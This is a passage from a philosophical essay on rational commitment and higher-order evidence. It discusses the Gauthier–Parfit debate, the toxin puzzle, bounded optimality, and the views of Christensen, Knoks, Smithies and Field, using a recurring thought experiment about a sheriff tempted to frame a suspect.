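This example refutes the claim about dispositions, but it is a weaker objection to Gauthier's 1994 test, which concerns what a person has to intend. The father can take the drug without intending to burn anything, and while hoping to keep his manuscripts safe, but the woman can't get the money without intending to drink. Parfit finished his paper in 1994 and says he hadn't tried to take Gauthier's latest work into account.

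His other example is harder to answer. Two people are on a desert island, and one has a bomb and uses threats to make the other his slave. The victim frees himself by becoming someone who ignores all threats, and his enemy can see that he has changed. Then, in a careless moment, the enemy threatens to blow them both up unless he hands over a coconut. Parfit considers three versions of Gauthier's view:

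- If it is rational to act on a disposition because one had good reason to expect it to help, the victim should refuse and die.
- If the disposition must actually have made his life better, he may now hand over the coconut. But suppose that it saved his life some time ago. Then he should refuse and die, even if rescuers have just landed and he would soon be free.
- If the disposition must be helping him now, he can hand over the coconut. But then people can also break their promises once they have received the benefit, and Gauthier loses his argument for keeping them.

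The 1994 test seems to have the same problem as the middle version. If the victim would have died years ago without his disposition, he is better off having had it, even if it kills him today. Gauthier could reply that he lets people change their minds when their circumstances differ significantly from what they reasonably expected, and the rescuers' arrival might count. But the more freely people can use this exception, the less their commitments are worth.

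Parfit also rejects the argument that we should accept Gauthier's view because our lives would go better if we did. He imagines a demon who rewards people for believing that nobody acts rationally unless they are called Bertie and wear a pink bow tie. It might be in our interests to believe this, but that wouldn't make it true.

### What the two sides disagree about

They disagree about whether a past benefit can be a present reason. Parfit asks why someone should act on a disposition that will now kill him merely because it once saved his life. He admits that the idea has some appeal for promises, since a person who has gained from being trustworthy may feel that she should also accept the losses it brings.

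This conflict rests on a disagreement about what rationality assesses. If it assesses acts, only the effects that an act can still have are relevant, and drinking can't affect the million dollars already in the bank. If it assesses ways of deciding, the money counts in favour of drinking, because the woman got it by deciding in that way. Gauthier thinks that beliefs and acts differ here. A belief should be judged by whether it is true, whatever procedure someone used to reach it, but he sees no similar standard for a single act. Parfit thinks there is one, namely whether the act serves the person's aims.

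Gauthier's best argument is that Parfit's theory puts rational people at a disadvantage. The self-interest theory that Parfit defends against Gauthier supports the intention but not the act, and the woman can't have the intention if she knows she won't act on it. Parfit replies that this is no objection, since any theory has to accept that being irrational is sometimes better for a person. Gauthier's own theory has a milder version of the same problem. He thinks nobody can rationally carry out a threat that would bring utter disaster on herself, so a rational person can't sincerely make one, even when making it would save her. He admits at the end of his paper that no account of reasons can guarantee that people who act on those reasons will do best as judged from every point in time.

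Parfit seems right about the coconut and the manuscripts, where the act is disastrous and helps nobody. Gauthier's view is more plausible where the act is part of a bargain that the person is still glad to have made, as with the farmer's help. The toxin puzzle is the hardest to judge because it is structured like the bargain, but drinking the toxin benefits nobody.

### Later replies

Greene goes further than Gauthier and recommends *inceptive maximization*, acting on the plan that had the highest expected value at the beginning. He defends it by treating rationality as a kind of reliability. Given a person's beliefs, a rational way of deciding tends to produce what she values, just as a reliable way of forming beliefs tends to produce true ones. Rational people should then usually do better than irrational people whose beliefs are equally accurate, and Greene thinks that people will, over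 time, adopt the rules that work best. Inceptive maximization explains why drinking the toxin is rational, but it seems to bring back the coconut problem in its original form, because ignoring threats was the best plan at the beginning, whatever happened later.

Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, questions the common claim that someone who resists temptation does better by her own standards, even though she acts against her preferences at the time. If those standards are her preferences, they have changed by the time she is tempted, and the argument fails. If they are more basic desires, her preferences may misrepresent them, and she has a straightforward reason to resist, usually without any special theory of resolute choice. For example, a preference for a second glass of wine may not reflect how much she wants to work after dinner.

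On this view, some apparent conflicts of the second kind involve a mistaken preference, even though the arithmetic is correct. The self-torturer may be an example, since his basic desires are for money and freedom from pain, and his preferences between neighbouring settings may be a poor summary of those desires. Thoma concludes that rationality in choosing means to ends allows more than standard decision theory does, unless a person also wants to make stable choices. This doesn't resolve the toxin case, because the woman wants to be rich and not to be ill, and in the afternoon her preference for not drinking reflects those desires perfectly.

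Others keep the self-torturer's preferences as they are. In *What's a rational self-torturer to do*, Portmore accepts that moving up always satisfies those preferences better than staying put, but denies that the self-torturer therefore ought always to move up. White considers an approach based on when it is rational to revise an earlier intention. The self-torturer at 250 has learned nothing new since he chose that setting, so a change of plan is hard to justify.

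### How much of the conflict comes from error

A simple way to classify a case is to imagine that the person has perfect judgement and see whether the conflict remains. It disappears for the sheriff and for Raz's tired investor. It remains in the toxin puzzle and in the cases of the two farmers, the bottle of wine, and Smart's deathbed promise about the jockey club.

Pure cases of this second kind are fairly rare. To construct one, Gauthier has to make his farmer a poor liar who is indifferent to her neighbour and about to move to Florida. If she cared about her neighbour or her reputation, returning the help might well be the best act anyway. Cumulative cases like smoking are much more common, but they usually involve some misjudgement too.

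Both kinds of conflict can affect the same rule. In the earlier example with equal stakes, a sheriff who never made mistakes would gain 20 units per 1,000 cases by framing people only when it was for the best. Suppose witnesses come forward only if they can tell that he would never frame anyone, and their help is worth 30 units. Then even this sheriff would do better to have the rule. But in each of the 20 real exceptions he would be like the woman with the vial, because he would already have the benefit and would only lose by following the rule.

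The ordinary sheriff makes so many mistakes that his evidence favours keeping the rule even when a case looks like an exception to him. He therefore never has to decide whether to honour a policy against his own best estimate. Gauthier and Parfit's dispute matters in practice only for people whose judgement is good enough to see the exception clearly, as the woman can with the toxin.

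## What full rationality asks of an agent who makes mistakes

Most of the sheriff's apparent exceptions are false alarms, but a few are real. Suppose that today's is real and that he has made no mistake. He reasons as anyone would who read the file with a clear head, and concludes with 95 per cent confidence that framing the suspect would do more good than harm. Then he remembers that only 18 of his 116 apparent exceptions were real, and he keeps his rule. If the possible gain and loss are one unit each, framing the suspect has an expected gain of 0.9 units based on the file alone, but an expected loss of about 0.69 based on his record.

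If framing the man really would have turned out best, the sheriff's refusal is what Parfit calls blameless wrongdoing. That verdict on the act leaves open whether he was fully rational or only as rational as someone with his failings can be.

### Agents who never miscalculate

On one reading, a fully rational agent never miscalculates. Schwarz points out that such an agent would not need reasoning to learn more, because she would already know everything that followed from what she knew. Needing to reason is then a sign of imperfection, and so is needing a rule that protects people from their own reasoning. The rule may be an excellent remedy, as glasses are for short sight, but a person who needs it is still not fully rational.

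No human being could meet this standard, but Christensen (2007) defends such ideals in *Does Murphy's Law Apply in Epistemology?*. No car can be perfectly efficient, but a more efficient car is better, other things being equal. And when we call someone with paranoid delusions irrational, we don't imply that he could do any better.

In *The Locality and Globality of Instrumental Rationality*, Kim is less willing to hold people to impossible standards. In one experiment, most students preferred a job paying $36,500 with 5 days' holiday to one paying $31,500 with 15 days. But when asked what salary would make the 5-day job exactly as good as the other, most named a figure above $36,500, which implies the opposite preference. Kim concludes that people often construct their preferences to suit the question. Perfectly coherent preferences over every possible decision would require thoughts too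 detailed for any human mind, so Kim thinks people aren't required to have them, just as they aren't required to consistently rank dog whistles they can't hear. Kim prefers to say that people are rational to varying degrees.

This excuses the sheriff from having a complete and consistent view of everything, but not from acting on today's calculation, which he did correctly. If he fell short by setting it aside, it wasn't because he couldn't find the right answer.

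### Allowing for limits

Around 1970 the statistician I. J. Good distinguished two kinds of rationality. *Type I rationality* is choosing whatever has the highest expected utility, as if thinking took no time or effort. *Type II rationality* also takes that time and effort into account. The bicycle buyer who did best by stopping after two hours of research was rational in the Type II sense, although a buyer who could think without time or effort would have continued until she was sure which bicycle was best.

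The time and effort of thinking matter less to the sheriff, whose problem is error. In 1995 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian described an idea that covers both problems. They called an agent *boundedly optimal* if no other program that could run on the same machine would do better in the situations it faces. Psychologists now use a similar idea, *resource rationality*, to study people. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths, who set out the approach in 2020, ask which strategy would give a human brain the best results after allowing for the time and effort it takes, then check whether people behave that way. For example, people's estimates tend to stay too close to whatever number they started from. This may be sensible, because each further adjustment takes time and removes less error than the one before.

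It would be better still to frame people only when doing so was for the best, but our sheriff can't carry out that program. Of the two he can carry out, always keeping the rule does better than overriding it whenever he thinks he sees an exception. Keeping the rule is therefore boundedly optimal for him, even though his calculation today is correct, because the standard applies to his whole way of deciding. He also doesn't have to work out which program is best. A theorist can compare them from outside, so the sheriff avoids the regress of deciding how to decide.

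On this account, the sheriff lacks nothing that he could have had. But he counts as rational whatever his reason for running the best program. He would be just as boundedly optimal if he kept the rule only to avoid the paperwork involved in framing people. The account is therefore too generous if calling someone rational is meant to praise how he responds to reasons.

### Ideals that conflict

Christensen's 2007 paper raises a problem for the first reading that has nothing to do with human weakness. If you have proved a theorem of logic and checked the proof several times, it would still be unwise to bet your house against a nickel that the proof is right, since you have probably made mistakes in your accounts after checking them just as carefully. So you should be slightly less than certain of the theorem. But the laws of probability assign every logical truth a probability of 1, so this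 caution violates them. Being certain would bring you closer to obeying those laws but make you less rational, so the comparison with cars has a limit.

A perfect reasoner with limited information would have the same problem. She may never have made a mistake, but her record can't rule out that she has just made her first one. Feeling clear-headed can't rule it out either, since some impairments are impossible to notice. If she were certain of each theorem while unsure of her own ability, she would, like Aisha after ten flights, credit herself with a perfect record that nobody had checked.

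Christensen concludes that three ideals conflict:

- Beliefs should respect logic.
- Beliefs should fit the evidence.
- Confidence in a conclusion should reflect one's view of how reliable the reasoning behind it was.

The title refers to Murphy's Law, that whatever can go wrong will. If it is even possible that the reasoner has made a mistake, she falls short, either by ignoring that possibility or by being less than certain of a logical truth.

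Christensen's *Higher-Order Evidence* (2010) applies this to stronger doubts. A perfect reasoner might get strong but misleading evidence that someone had given her a drug that distorts reasoning. Rational people respect misleading evidence when they can't tell that it is misleading, so she should become less confident in her conclusions. Like Aisha, she then can't give all her evidence its due, which leaves her worse off in one respect.

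A sheriff who had never made a mistake, but whose records falsely showed 98 of them, would therefore have to keep the rule as well. This undermines the idea that rules are only for people who miscalculate. What matters is whether a person has evidence that she miscalculates, and a perfect reasoner can have that too. (She may need the evidence to be misleading, but the same is true of many things that rational people believe.)

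On Christensen's view, our sheriff gave the best response available to him but still lost something, because his confidence no longer matches what the file supports. He is "ideally rational" if the phrase means having the best beliefs one can have given one's evidence, but not if it means satisfying every ideal. Christensen suspects that the difference is hardly more than verbal.

### Requirements that can give way

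In *Misleading Higher-Order Evidence, Conflicting Ideals, and Defeasible Logic*, Knoks (2021) explains how someone can break a requirement of rationality and still be fully rational. In the main example, Sherlock Holmes correctly concludes that the maid committed a murder, then learns that Professor Moriarty has drugged his tea. The drug ruins most detectives' judgement without their noticing. Holmes is one of the 5 per cent who are immune, but he doesn't know it.

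The sheriff's position is similar. The file supports believing that framing the suspect would be best. His record supports believing that the file doesn't support this. It also seems irrational to hold a belief while thinking that one's evidence doesn't support it. He can satisfy any two of these requirements but not all three. If all three were strict, he would be in a dilemma where whatever he believed would be irrational.

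Knoks treats the requirements of rationality as *defeasible*, meaning that one can give way to another. Suppose you have promised to have dinner alone with each of two twins on the same evening. You can't keep both promises, but you should still keep one. More generally, you find the largest sets of requirements that you can satisfy together, and you ought to do whatever every one of these sets requires. So Holmes should hold at least one of the two beliefs, that the maid did it or that his evidence doesn't support this. If he holds only the second, he breaks a requirement, but Knoks still counts his response as fully rational.

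This clears the sheriff who keeps his rule, but it would also clear a sheriff who kept believing that framing was best and might well act on that belief. Knoks suggests avoiding this by giving requirements different weights, just as a promise to have dinner with a friend gives way to the need to rescue a drowning child. The weights depend on the details. Knoks thinks that if a security camera had filmed someone who looked just like the maid committing the murder, and the drug was only known to affect reasoning about complicated evidence, Holmes could rationally go on believing that she did it.

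Knoks doesn't say where the weights come from in general, but the arithmetic gives a reasonable answer for the sheriff. The requirement to believe what the file supports should give way, because his conclusion depends on complicated predictions about a riot and his bad record comes from conclusions of just this kind.

### One ideal and two standards

Smithies, in *The Unity of Evidence and Coherence*, denies that the ideals conflict. A student who must choose between fighting for his country and caring for his mother can weigh one against the other because he has reason to value both. Smithies doubts that we can weigh coherence against evidence in this way. If coherence gives us reasons for belief, then evidence isn't the only source of such reasons, contrary to what many philosophers think. If it doesn't, then it gives us nothing to weigh against the evidence.

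Smithies's solution is that evidence never supports incoherent beliefs, because the truths of logic, and the truths about what evidence supports, are certain on any evidence. Learning that you are tired or drugged changes which policy you should adopt, but it doesn't make a theorem less probable. In his example, Holmes and Watson have the same evidence, and it incriminates the butler. By *ideal standards*, both should believe the butler is guilty. But Watson knows he is bad at reading complicated evidence, so by *non-ideal standards* he should suspend judgement. As with Schoenfield's plans, "proportion your beliefs to your evidence" is always the best rule to follow, but not the best one for Watson to try to follow.

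So our sheriff should have been 95 per cent confident by ideal standards and was right to keep his rule by non-ideal ones. This view doesn't require the impossible of him, and it explains why caution is worthwhile, since caution brings him as close to the ideal as he can expect to get. But it has the strange consequence that if a leading logician tells you a true theorem is false, your evidence still makes the theorem certain, although by non-ideal standards you should doubt it. "Evidence" in this sense is of little use as a guide for someone who doesn't already know what it supports.

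### Beliefs that don't fit together

The accounts so far treat holding a belief that one considers irrational as at least a fault. In *Embracing Incoherence*, Field argues that rationality sometimes requires it. People can have misleading evidence about what rationality requires, just as they can about anything else. They should then believe what that evidence supports, and still do what rationality actually requires. Field distinguishes this from the view that people sometimes face genuine dilemmas between two incompatible requirements. On Field's view, there is one requirement, which people can meet by being incoherent.

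Field also thinks incoherence can be useful. Suppose Billy and Sanjay have both spent the night reading conspiracy theories, and in the morning each sees a BBC report that contradicts the theories. Billy dismisses the report and stays perfectly coherent. Sanjay believes it, notices the conflict and is puzzled. His beliefs are less coherent, but unlike Billy he has a reason to look into the matter.

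What this implies for the sheriff depends on what rationality requires of him, which Field's argument doesn't settle. If rationality requires him to believe what the file supports, as the steadfast view holds, he should be confident that framing is best while also believing that he shouldn't be confident of it. If it requires him to allow for his record, he has no misleading evidence about rationality and no reason to be incoherent. The argument's useful lesson for him may be Sanjay's, that a clash between calculation and record is a reason to get someone else to read the file.

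In *Epistemic Akrasia*, Christensen accepts that it can be rational to hold a belief while thinking it irrational, but only in some cases. Chitra's philosophy professors have persuaded her that only deductive reasoning is rational, although they agree that beliefs based on past experience are usually accurate. So she is confident that her sandwich won't poison her, but thinks this confidence is irrational. Both beliefs seem reasonable given what she has learned. Anya, a doctor who has been awake for 30 hours and often gets doses wrong when tired, can't reasonably do the same. If she stays confident in a dose while thinking her confidence is irrational, she is ignoring evidence that the dose is wrong.

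Chitra doubts whether her belief is rational, not whether it is true. But the sheriff is like Anya, because his record consists of wrong answers, not right answers reached by bad reasoning. He therefore shouldn't keep his belief while he has these doubts.

### Differences of substance and of wording

One way to tell whether two accounts really disagree is to check whether they ever imply different advice for the sheriff. Christensen, Smithies (by non-ideal standards) and the theorists of bounded optimality would all tell him to keep the rule, and Knoks's account implies the same with the weights suggested above. They differ over whether to call him fully rational because they judge him by different standards. It is true both that he made the best possible use of what he had and that a reasoner who knew she was reading the file correctly would have done better.

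The steadfast view, and Field's if combined with it, implies different advice for him. If he should be 95 per cent confident, then at equal stakes he should frame the suspect, which would have been right today. But, like the two pilots, he can't tell whether the advice is meant for him. Knoks's account without weights also differs in substance, because it permits both answers.

Philosophers also disagree about whether the quality of a person's reasoning still counts when they set its conclusion aside. Christensen's 2007 paper compares Cherry, who reasons flawlessly, with Kelly, who blunders. They reach the same conclusion and have the same mild doubts about their own abilities, and Christensen thinks Cherry's confidence is more rational. Now suppose two sheriffs both think they see an exception and both keep the rule, but only one has read the file correctly. By the standard of bounded optimality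 they are equally rational, because they decide in the same way. On Christensen's approach, the one who read it correctly has done better in one respect, even though both did the same thing. This makes no difference to what either should do tonight, but it would matter to anyone deciding which of them to trust with exceptions in future.
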